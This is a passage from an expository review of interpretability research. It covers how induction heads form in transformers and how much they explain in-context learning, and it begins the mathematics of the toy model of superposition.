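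A two-layer transformer predicted the character after a trigger's second and later occurrences with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every string, and 95 per cent when they varied between strings. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent.

To follow the learning in detail, Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. They treated each remaining matrix as an associative memory, which is a list of pairs stored as a sum:

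W = Σ α_ij v_j u_i^T

Here u_i is an input vector, v_j is an output vector, and α_ij is the strength of the link between them. Each term v_j u_i^T is an outer product, a matrix that turns u_i into v_j and any vector at right angles to u_i into zero. Suppose W stores the pairs "blue → fox" and "fox → hid". Multiplying W by the vector for "blue" gives the vector for "fox", plus the vector for "hid" scaled by the overlap between "blue" and "fox". This extra term is the same kind of interference that superposition causes. It is small because random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.09 for the 128 dimensions in this experiment.

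Ordinary gradient descent builds such lists. If a single matrix connects the embeddings to the logits, each step adds an outer product for every pair of tokens, weighted by how much the network underestimates the chance that the second token follows the first. If the network overestimates that chance, the weight is negative and the step weakens the link between the two tokens.

In this simplified network, the induction circuit needs three lists, which the network learns from the output backwards:

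| Order | Matrix | Pairs it has to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output matrix of the second layer | a token the head has copied → the logit for that token |
| 2 | Key matrix of the second layer | the current token → the note "after this token" |
| 3 | Key matrix of the first layer | each position → the position before it |

At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so the second layer outputs an average of the whole string. If a trigger has appeared before, that average must include the right answer, while any other character may be missing. Promoting whatever the average contains is slightly better than guessing, so the output matrix learns to do this. Once copying works, attending to the right places improves predictions, so the second layer's key matrix starts to learn, followed by the first layer's.

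Bietti and colleagues tested this order by freezing different matrices for the first 300 steps. The output matrix could learn on its own, but the two key matrices learned nothing until it had. The researchers also proved, for an idealised setup with unlimited data, that one gradient step on each matrix in this order is enough to produce the circuit. This resolves the second puzzle, at least for their data, because the last part of the circuit is slightly useful before the others exist.

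### Single tokens before pairs

The trigger task mixes memorised pairs with pairs from the context. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) removed the memorised part by drawing each training sequence from a new random Markov chain of order 1, with two or three symbols.

For chains of this order, the counting strategy described earlier means counting pairs of consecutive symbols. If the current symbol is i, the estimated probability that j comes next is (c_ij + 1)/(N_i + k), where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i so far, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. The 1 and the k come from assuming that, before any evidence, every set of probabilities is equally likely.

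Take the sequence b b c a b b c a b c. The current symbol is c, which has had a successor twice, and both times the successor was a. The estimate for a is therefore (2 + 1)/(2 + 3) = 3/5. A network that only counts single symbols would bet on b, the most frequent one:

| Strategy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Single-symbol frequencies | 1/5 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| Pair estimate | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

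Two-layer attention-only transformers went through these three strategies in order. The loss fell quickly to the level of single-symbol counting, stayed almost flat for a long time, then fell quickly again as an induction head formed and the predictions approached the pair estimate. In the same year, Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages using the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity.

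The middle stage seems to slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which single-symbol frequencies carry no information, the models learned to count pairs much sooner and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified network whose only adjustable parts are a list of weights for how far back the first layer looks and a matrix the second layer uses to compare symbols. After one gradient step, the matrix already favours matching symbols, but the list still gives the most weight to the current position. Only after the second step does it give the most weight to the previous symbol. The second layer therefore again learns its part before the first, though they found the evidence for this order less clear in the full transformer. The simplified network is also a poor model of the plateau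 because it spends little or no time counting single symbols.

The analysis of the stripped-down model also predicted that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would temporarily favour looking back three or five symbols as well as one, but not two or four. When there are only two symbols, some random chains tend to repeat the last symbol and others tend to alternate. The symbol three places back gives the same hint as the one directly before, only weaker. The symbol two places back gives the right hint in a repeating chain and the wrong one in an alternating chain, so on average it is useless. Edelman and colleagues then found the same pattern in real transformers, shortly before the second drop in the loss.

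*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the training data in this task is effectively unlimited because every sequence is new. The study does not examine what happens when the kind of chain changes after training.

### Why the first layer looks one token back

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved a more general result that includes the induction head as one case. Their data has a hidden graph that connects each position to at most one earlier position, its parent. The graph is the same for every sequence, but the probabilities of each token given its parent change from sequence to sequence. If every position's parent is the one before it, the sequence is a Markov chain. If each even position's parent is the odd position before it, the sequence is a list of question-and-answer pairs.

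Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer solves this task, and that the first layer learns to attend from each position to its parent. For Markov chains, training produces a previous-token head followed by an induction head.

In the proof, the gradient of the first layer's attention measures how much information each pair of positions shares, using a version of mutual information called χ². Each random step in a chain can only lose information, so a token shares more information with its parent than with its grandparent. The largest entries in the gradient therefore mark the links of the hidden graph. In experiments with ten symbols and sequences of 20 tokens, the trained attention weights matched the graph.

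The network in the proof places the outputs of its layers side by side, so they don't interfere with each other as they can in an ordinary residual stream, which adds them together. Nichani and colleagues showed that this makes the vectors longer but does not change what a network can compute. Their theorem therefore doesn't depend on features or superposition, and would still hold if Anthropic's account of language models were wrong. For graphs in which a position has several parents, they built a solution with several heads and found that training reaches it, but they did not prove that it must.

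### Why the change is abrupt

In 2023 the physicist Gautam Reddy studied why induction heads form abruptly. His networks had two attention layers and a small classifier. They read a list of labeled items and then had to label one more item, which matched an item in the list. The ability to read the label from the list appeared suddenly, along with an induction head. Reddy then reduced the head to a formula with a few parameters and traced the jump to three nested operations that the network learns in sequence.

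Such a chain can form suddenly because strengthening one part adds little benefit while the others are weak, but much more once they work. Suppose a circuit's benefit is the product of the strengths of its three parts. If all three are at 0.1, raising one of them to 0.2 adds only 0.001 to the benefit. If the other two have already reached 0.8, the same increase adds 0.064, which is 64 times as much.

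In 2024 Singh and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by intervening during training, an idea they took from optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Throughout training they clamped some of the network's activity, for example to what a finished part of the circuit would produce, and watched how the rest developed. They concluded that three smaller circuits interact to cause the sudden change. One passes information about the previous token forward, one finds the match, and one copies the answer. Clamping gives stronger evidence than watching the parts appear together, because it shows which parts depend on others to develop.

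*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a phase transition, like water freezing. It studies only the first half of the circuit, a single attention head that has to output the previous token at every position. It calculates how probable each attention pattern is after a network has learned from P sequences, rather than following training step by step. The calculation reduces to two numbers, which measure how evenly the head attends to everything and how strongly it attends to the previous token.

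With standard softmax attention, even attention and copying are separate solutions, each more probable than the patterns close to it. As the number of training sequences, P, grows, copying becomes more probable relative to even attention. In the paper's main example, copying became the more probable of the two at around 300 sequences, so the most probable pattern changed abruptly, which physicists call a first-order transition. With linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax, the head first learns to attend evenly to everything and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Networks trained with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, closely matched these predictions for a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes.

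In this theory, the jump is between separate networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw a jump during the training of a single network. The two are related, since a language model that trains for longer also sees more text, but the theory does not directly explain a bump in a loss curve.

### What the training text has to contain

Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that networks learn to use their context more readily when the training data is bursty, meaning that the same items appear in clusters. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Musat, Pimentel and colleagues derived a similar effect from the learning process itself. They criticised earlier proofs for training one component at a time, and instead let all parts of the attention circuit learn together.

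Musat and colleagues showed that, for a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and sufficiently symmetric data, training can be described with 28 numbers. In experiments, only four of these grew much. Three correspond to the parts of the induction head (attending to the previous token, matching and copying), and the fourth corresponds to memorising fixed pairs such as "Alan Turing". When they let only those four numbers change during training, the network learned in nearly the same way.

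The network memorises first, and the questions it can answer from memory then no longer train it to form an induction head. Suppose a fraction r of the questions concern tokens that are too rare to memorise, and the memorised answer is wrong for a fraction v of the rest. Musat and colleagues proved that the gradient for the induction head then shrinks to about r + (1 − r)v times its original size. If both fractions are one tenth, it falls to about a fifth. Edelman and colleagues found a similar delay, with single-symbol counts in place of memorised pairs. Musat and colleagues also proved that burstiness increases the gradient, which is about b times as large if the relevant pair appears b times in a long context.

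Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the effect of repetition using data closer to real language. They trained 60 small models on artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of web pages, and varied how often a token that has already appeared comes up again (frequency) and how often it is then followed by the same token as before (reliability).

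Both the frequency and the reliability of repeats mattered, but reliability mattered more than twice as much. Induction heads formed when repeats were rare (10 per cent) but reliable (90 per cent), and did not form when repeats were common (90 per cent) but unreliable (10 per cent). The text contained the same number of completed repetitions of a pair in both cases, so that number alone cannot explain the difference.

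Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on real web text selected to have more or less repetition. More repetition made the heads stronger and made them develop faster once they had started, which supports the prediction that burstiness strengthens the push towards an induction head. It had no statistically significant effect on when the heads started to develop.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the individual training texts that lead to induction heads. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a model would differ if one training example had been given more weight. They measured the effect on a particular head instead of the whole model. They then retrained four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, made induction heads form later, and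 repeating those texts made them form sooner. Removing or repeating random texts made almost no difference.

Many of the influential texts were repetitive LaTeX and XML code, and some were strings of repeated gibberish. Chen and colleagues had another language model write programs that generate text with the same patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction heads' scores by 10 to 16 per cent by the end of the period they studied, compared with ordinary training. This supports the theories, because repetition sped up the development of induction heads in networks learning from ordinary text.

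### When the heads appear

Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads start to form: the batch size B, which is the number of texts the model reads per update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each. Their formula for the number of updates is

U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With contexts of 1,024 tokens and batches of 16, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 512, it gives about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. With larger batches, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more text.

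The formula fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across these models, but part of this agreement is automatic because both counts include the batch and context sizes as factors. For each of six settings, three random starting points gave nearly the same onset, which is better evidence that the timing is regular. The formula is a fit to measurements and does not follow from any of the theories above.

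Zucchet and colleagues found in 2025 that longer contexts delay learning in an artificial associative recall task, because the network has more distractors to search through. This result does not carry over to real text, where Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form sooner with longer contexts. They suggest that a longer context also gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, and that these benefits outweigh the harder search. Theorists who lengthen the context but keep the number of repeats fixed would miss this effect.

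Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses settings known before training starts to predict when copying will begin, and Lavie and colleagues' equations do something similar for the copying task. Lavie and colleagues argue that nobody could foresee the onset by watching the network, because a first-order transition gives no warning, and they may be right about that.

Chen and colleagues found no sign that induction heads form suddenly because the model happens to be trained on especially useful text at the right moment. The influential texts were spread evenly over training, and texts from earlier or later worked as well as those from the period when the heads formed. The heads kept growing even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the texts in that period. They concluded that the model steadily accumulates what it needs and changes suddenly once it passes a threshold.

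The even spread is weak evidence for this, because Pythia's training data was already shuffled. The swapped texts are better evidence, because they show that the timing of a text hardly matters. That fits the theories well, since a chain of dependent parts can change suddenly while the data stays the same. But Chen and colleagues did not measure a quantity that builds up steadily inside the network, so the threshold remains an interpretation. Like Aoyama and colleagues, they also scored whole heads rather than the separate matrices, so the output-first order of learning remains untested in language models.

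Forming induction heads earlier is not always better. Aoyama and colleagues found that, with the context size fixed, raising the batch size to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss, but raising it further increased the loss again.

### Which heads form

In a network with more than two layers, several pairs of heads could form the circuit. Musat and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with one head per layer, in which the previous-token head and the induction head can sit in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three circuits do the same job, and the random starting weights determined which one the network learned.

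The circuit in layers 2 and 3 usually formed when it had the largest starting weights, but this rule did not hold for the other circuits. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed a large starting weight of its own and also one that belonged to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 are compatible because they can share a previous-token head, whereas the circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 for a different purpose. In their account, large starting weights for that circuit hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, which allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to form.

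These were small attention-only networks trained on artificial data. Language models have many heads per layer, so several circuits can form side by side. Chen and colleagues found that the texts that influenced one induction head in the smallest Pythia model also influenced the others. The same data therefore seems to promote induction in any head capable of it, and the starting weights probably help determine which heads develop it.

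## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in large models

Language models reliably form induction heads, but it is less clear how much these heads contribute to in-context learning once formed. Olsson and colleagues proposed that they carry out most of it, even in the largest models. If so, one simple circuit would explain most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Outside researchers could test this directly by removing the heads from a public model and measuring what it could no longer do.

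### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss at the 50th token and its loss at the 500th. Early in training, the gap was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It grew to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there for the rest of training. At a gap of 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

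The researchers also carried out more than 50,000 ablations, in which they switched off a head and measured the damage. They grouped their evidence into six arguments and graded how well each one supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning (a dash means they gave no grade):

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads form just as in-context learning improves | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
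| 2. Changing the architecture so that the heads form more easily shifts both | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| 3. Switching off the heads greatly reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | – |
| 4. Some heads that copy random text also match abstract patterns | – | plausibility |
| 5. The known circuit could also work on more abstract information | weak, mechanistic | – |
| 6. Small and large models look alike on these measurements | – | analogy |

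The second argument uses a modified transformer. Normally, the QK circuit compares the current token with information stored at each earlier position, called its key. The modified version mixes each position's key with the key before it, so a single layer can match a token and copy the one after it. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely show, and two-layer models developed it sooner than ordinary ones.

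For the fourth argument, Olsson and colleagues examined their 13-billion-parameter model. They gave it lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. That head also passed the strict test on repeated random tokens.

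The timing in the first argument could have another cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at that moment to combine layers in general, which would allow many other mechanisms to form alongside induction heads. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous. The changes in individual predictions are more specific evidence. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". An induction head should predict "Dursley" again the third time, and the model did become worse at predicting "Potter" there after the transition.

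### Removing the heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads from two public models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by how strongly each attends to the expected token in repeated random text, then replaced the output of the top 1 or 3 per cent with each head's average output on ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

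They measured accuracy after a few worked examples, known as few-shot accuracy. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeat a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. Guessing gives about 50 per cent. With ten examples, the accuracies were:

| Model | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Induction pattern blocked in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
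| Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 65.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.1 |

One per cent of Llama's heads is about 10 out of 1,024. For the last column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to labels and separators that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM it did slightly more, so the heads' contribution depends on attending to those places. But a head that uses earlier labels to identify the task would attend to the same places as one that copies a label, so the experiment does not show what information the heads retrieve.

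Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads from Llama reduced this benefit by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for removing random heads. In a sentiment task the benefit fell by 113 per cent, meaning that the examples now slightly lowered accuracy. Hate speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads from Llama was not clearly worse than removing random ones.

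These results are good evidence that the heads matter for few-shot learning in large models, but they do not show that the heads account for most of it. Crosbie and Shutova point out that an ablation cannot rule out other mechanisms.

There is also some doubt about which heads count as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues define them by both attention and copying, but Crosbie and Shutova tested only attention, because Bansal and colleagues had found in 2023 that heads that matter little to induction can also score well on copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also tests only attention, while *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) ranks heads by a copying score and removes the top 2 per cent in each layer. Testing attention alone can include the wrong heads. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues had found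 a few heads that attend to the expected token but make it less likely.

### Heads that carry a summary of the task

Copying doesn't help with some few-shot prompts. After "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", the answer "dry" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues independently found vectors inside language models that represent such tasks. Adding one of these vectors, called a function vector, to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any useful examples. Function-vector heads are the attention heads that produce these vectors.

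Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To calculate a head's function-vector score, they averaged its output over many prompts for one task. They then replaced the head's output with that average while the model processed prompts with shuffled example answers. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

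The two groups of heads were mostly separate. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90 per cent of heads. Removing heads with high induction scores can therefore also remove some heads that carry information about the task.

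Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by leaving the top function-vector heads intact when they removed induction heads, and leaving the top induction heads intact when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference grew with model size.

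The damage from removing function-vector heads is the less surprising result, because the score selects heads that help with few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to select and test these heads, but they selected induction heads using random text, which has little to do with the test. The small effect of removing the other induction heads is more informative, because it suggests that Crosbie and Shutova's ablations did much of their damage through heads that also carry function vectors. The choice of tasks may also explain some of the disagreement, since a head can copy "Foo" and "Bar" from the prompt.

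Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to improve at the same time. Function-vector heads did not appear until around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

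One explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt seem to favour this explanation, although some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They also consider whether the heads that change combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because they split their attention between the two. If so, function-vector heads with no induction behaviour should matter less, but removing those heads did considerable damage.

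### Copying tokens and copying meanings

One of the induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' largest model helped translate text as well as copy it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models largely use different heads for the two tasks. Token induction heads copy the next token exactly, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

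To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string, so that "waxwing" should come next. They took each head's output at the end of the repeated string and inserted it into a prompt whose first half contained different tokens. A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely. If it also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it has probably copied the whole word. The heads that scored highest on this test tended to attend to the last token of the word, and few were also among the best at copying single tokens.

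Feucht and colleagues then removed each group of heads while the model copied lists of ten words or converted them into translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, removing token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but not translation, while removing concept heads damaged all three kinds of conversion but not exact copying. The model could still copy English words after losing either group because it could use the other. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but removing token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b.

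When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, Llama-2-7b paraphrased it. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote equivalent code in a different form.

Another experiment separated concept heads from function-vector heads. The researchers took the outputs of concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. Concept heads therefore seem to supply the meaning of a word, and function-vector heads the operation to apply to it, such as translating it into a particular language. The division is not complete, because in both Llama models the strongest concept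 head was also the strongest function-vector head.

### In-context learning that fades

Olsson and colleagues were more confident that induction heads drive in-context learning when it first appears than that they still do at the end of training. Singh, Chan and colleagues showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that a network can lose the ability altogether. They trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each character had the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or read it from labelled examples of the same character in the prompt. To test in-context learning, they replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each prompt.

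The networks learned to read the labels from the prompt and later stopped doing so, even as their training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had ended their earlier experiments after 500,000 steps, too soon to see this, whereas most of the new ones ran for 50 million. Making the networks deeper did not stop them from losing this ability. Training on more kinds of character slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

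Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, identified what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only network. By the end of training, the network has memorised which label belongs to each character, and it looks for that label anywhere in the prompt and copies it. If the prompt swaps the labels of two characters, the network follows the prompt early in training but later gives the label it has memorised.

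The induction heads in the second layer hardly change during this switch, but the heads in the first layer go from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. A head can therefore keep copying after the network has stopped learning from its context, so finding induction heads in a finished model does not show what the model uses them for. The memorised strategy also helps in-context learning appear, because both need the same second-layer heads. When the researchers made the image in question identical to its example in the prompt, in-context learning persisted.

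The language models described here show little sign of such fading. Olsson and colleagues' score stayed level until the end of training, and few-shot accuracy kept rising in the Pythia models. Memorising a fixed set of labels is also far easier than memorising everything a text might repeat.

### What is left of the hypothesis

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring in-context learning in two ways, by how loss changes with token position and by few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues chose loss because it does not depend on a selection of tasks, and they expected the two measures to correlate on average. Yin and Steinhardt measured both in models with more than 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, but removing function-vector heads affected few-shot accuracy more.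 Long texts repeat names and phrases, so copying lowers the loss at later tokens even if it contributes little to a task like finding antonyms.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at tokens 50 and 500 of a text. The score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, although larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks. They listed this as an unexplained curiosity and found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't capture.

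The original claim still holds for small attention-only models, where ablations directly support it. In large models, induction heads contribute to in-context learning but probably do not account for most few-shot accuracy. Their share of the improvement in loss is still unknown. Yin and Steinhardt showed only that induction heads matter more to that improvement than function-vector heads do, and that the difference shrinks as models grow.

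The hypothesis could still hold under a broader definition of induction heads, since Olsson and colleagues always allowed for inexact matching. Concept heads fit such a definition fairly well, and Yang and colleagues' 2025 work on abstract variables calls function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads". But if every head that finds a pattern in the prompt counts as an induction head, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that attention heads do in-context learning.

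Induction heads remain a standard example in mechanistic interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a case study in three chapters. Induction heads may matter more during training than in the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing them during training to see how function-vector heads then develop. If function-vector heads failed to form, few-shot learning would depend on induction heads even in models that no longer need them once trained.

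## The toy model of superposition and its mathematical solutions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on made-up features. Outside researchers have since worked out the best such network in several special cases. Their results confirm that superposition is the better solution when features are rare, but give much less support to the geometric shapes that made the 2022 paper famous.

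### The model

Each input is a list of n numbers, x_1 to x_n, one for each feature. A feature is absent (x_i = 0) with probability S. When it is present, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that it is present. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then expands them back into n numbers:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

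Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The dot product W_i · W_j measures how much feature j interferes with the output for feature i. A positive entry in the bias vector b lets the network output the average value of a feature it doesn't store, and a negative entry cancels small amounts of interference.

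The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is and averaged over inputs:

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Without the ReLU, the best network with m dimensions stores only the m most important features, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. As the features became sparser, superposition appeared first among the less important ones, which the ReLU network stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

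### Two features in one dimension

With two equally important features and one dimension, W is a pair of numbers. The network can store one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions.

Setting W = (1, 0) drops the second feature. The network then rebuilds the first feature perfectly and outputs a constant for the second. The best constant is the second feature's average value, p/2, which the bias can supply, so the loss is that feature's variance. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the variance is p/3 − p²/4.

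To store both, set W = (1, −1) and both biases to zero. The outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1).

| Features present | Probability | Outputs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | both zero | 0 |
| One | 2p(1 − p) | both correct | 0 |
| Both | p² | the larger minus the smaller, and zero | 1/3 |

When both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, and there are two outputs, which gives 1/3. The loss is therefore p²/3, and superposition is better if

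p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7.

At p = 0.1, dropping a feature adds about 0.031 to the loss, while superposition adds about 0.003. The ratio between the two grows as features become rarer, because the loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to p and the loss from superposition shrinks in proportion to p².

The derivation is correct for these fixed weights and biases, but the opposite pair can do better if they are allowed to vary. A small positive bias offsets some of the error when both features are present. At p = 4/7, a bias of about 0.11 on each output lowers the loss by about 12 per cent. If the bias can vary but the weights stay at 1 and −1, the crossing point rises to about p = 0.63. Weights of larger magnitude would also help. So 4/7 is the boundary between two particular solutions, and superposition remains worthwhile for somewhat more frequent features.

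Tom McGrath solved this case exactly in his comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, letting the weights vary freely and leaving out the biases. He split the average over inputs according to which features are present, and replaced each ReLU by restricting the integral to the region where its input is positive. He could then plot the loss for every pair of weights. The best weights often differed somewhat from 1, 0 and −1, and they could shift smoothly as sparsity changed.

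In the extra solution that McGrath found, both weights are about 1/√2. Both outputs are then the average of the two inputs, so they don't distinguish the features. This happens when both features are frequent and important. For equally important features, this solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3, so averaging is better. With a bias, the network can drop one feature and predict its mean, which has the same loss as averaging. McGrath's extra phase is a real property of the model he solved, but it depends partly on that model having no biases.

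### The phase diagram

Now let the second feature have importance I, while the first keeps importance 1. With the same fixed weights, the three options cost:

| Solution | W | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the second feature | (1, 0) | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Ignore the first feature | (0, 1) | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Store both as opposites | (1, −1) | (1 + I)p²/6 |

Superposition has the lowest loss if neither feature is more than 2/p − 5/2 times as important as the other. That limit is 1 at p = 4/7, 1.5 at p = 0.5 and 17.5 at p = 0.1. A plot of relative importance against sparsity, which physicists call a phase diagram, therefore has three regions, and the superposition region widens as features become rarer.

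Elhage and colleagues drew one diagram from formulas and another from trained networks, with relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. Both diagrams had sharp boundaries. In the formulas, two loss curves cross at a boundary, so the lowest loss changes continuously but the weights that achieve it jump, which makes this a first-order transition. The diagram from trained networks was blurry near the point where all three regions meet, and McGrath attributed the blur to the smooth shift in the best weights.

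McGrath's exact solution also suggested why features in larger toy networks suddenly jumped from one arrangement to another during training, with the loss dropping each time. He found that some settings have two separate minima, so a network could stay in one for a while and then move to the other. He expected the same in larger networks but did not prove it.

### Fractions of a dimension

In a bigger network, several features can share several dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured a feature's share, which they called its dimensionality, as

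D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

They then trained networks with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, the average dimensionality stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. The values for individual features clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a symmetrical shape:

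| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can hold many of these shapes, each in its own set of dimensions at right angles to the others, so features in different shapes do not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an opposite pair. Each feature in the triangle had a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair had 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5.

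To see where the shapes come from, group the inputs by how many features are present. If features are very rare, most of the loss comes from inputs with exactly one. Suppose that every stored feature has length 1 and that all biases are zero. The network then reads the feature that is present correctly, and the only error is the interference it causes in the others. Added up over all features, this error is

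(1/3) Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

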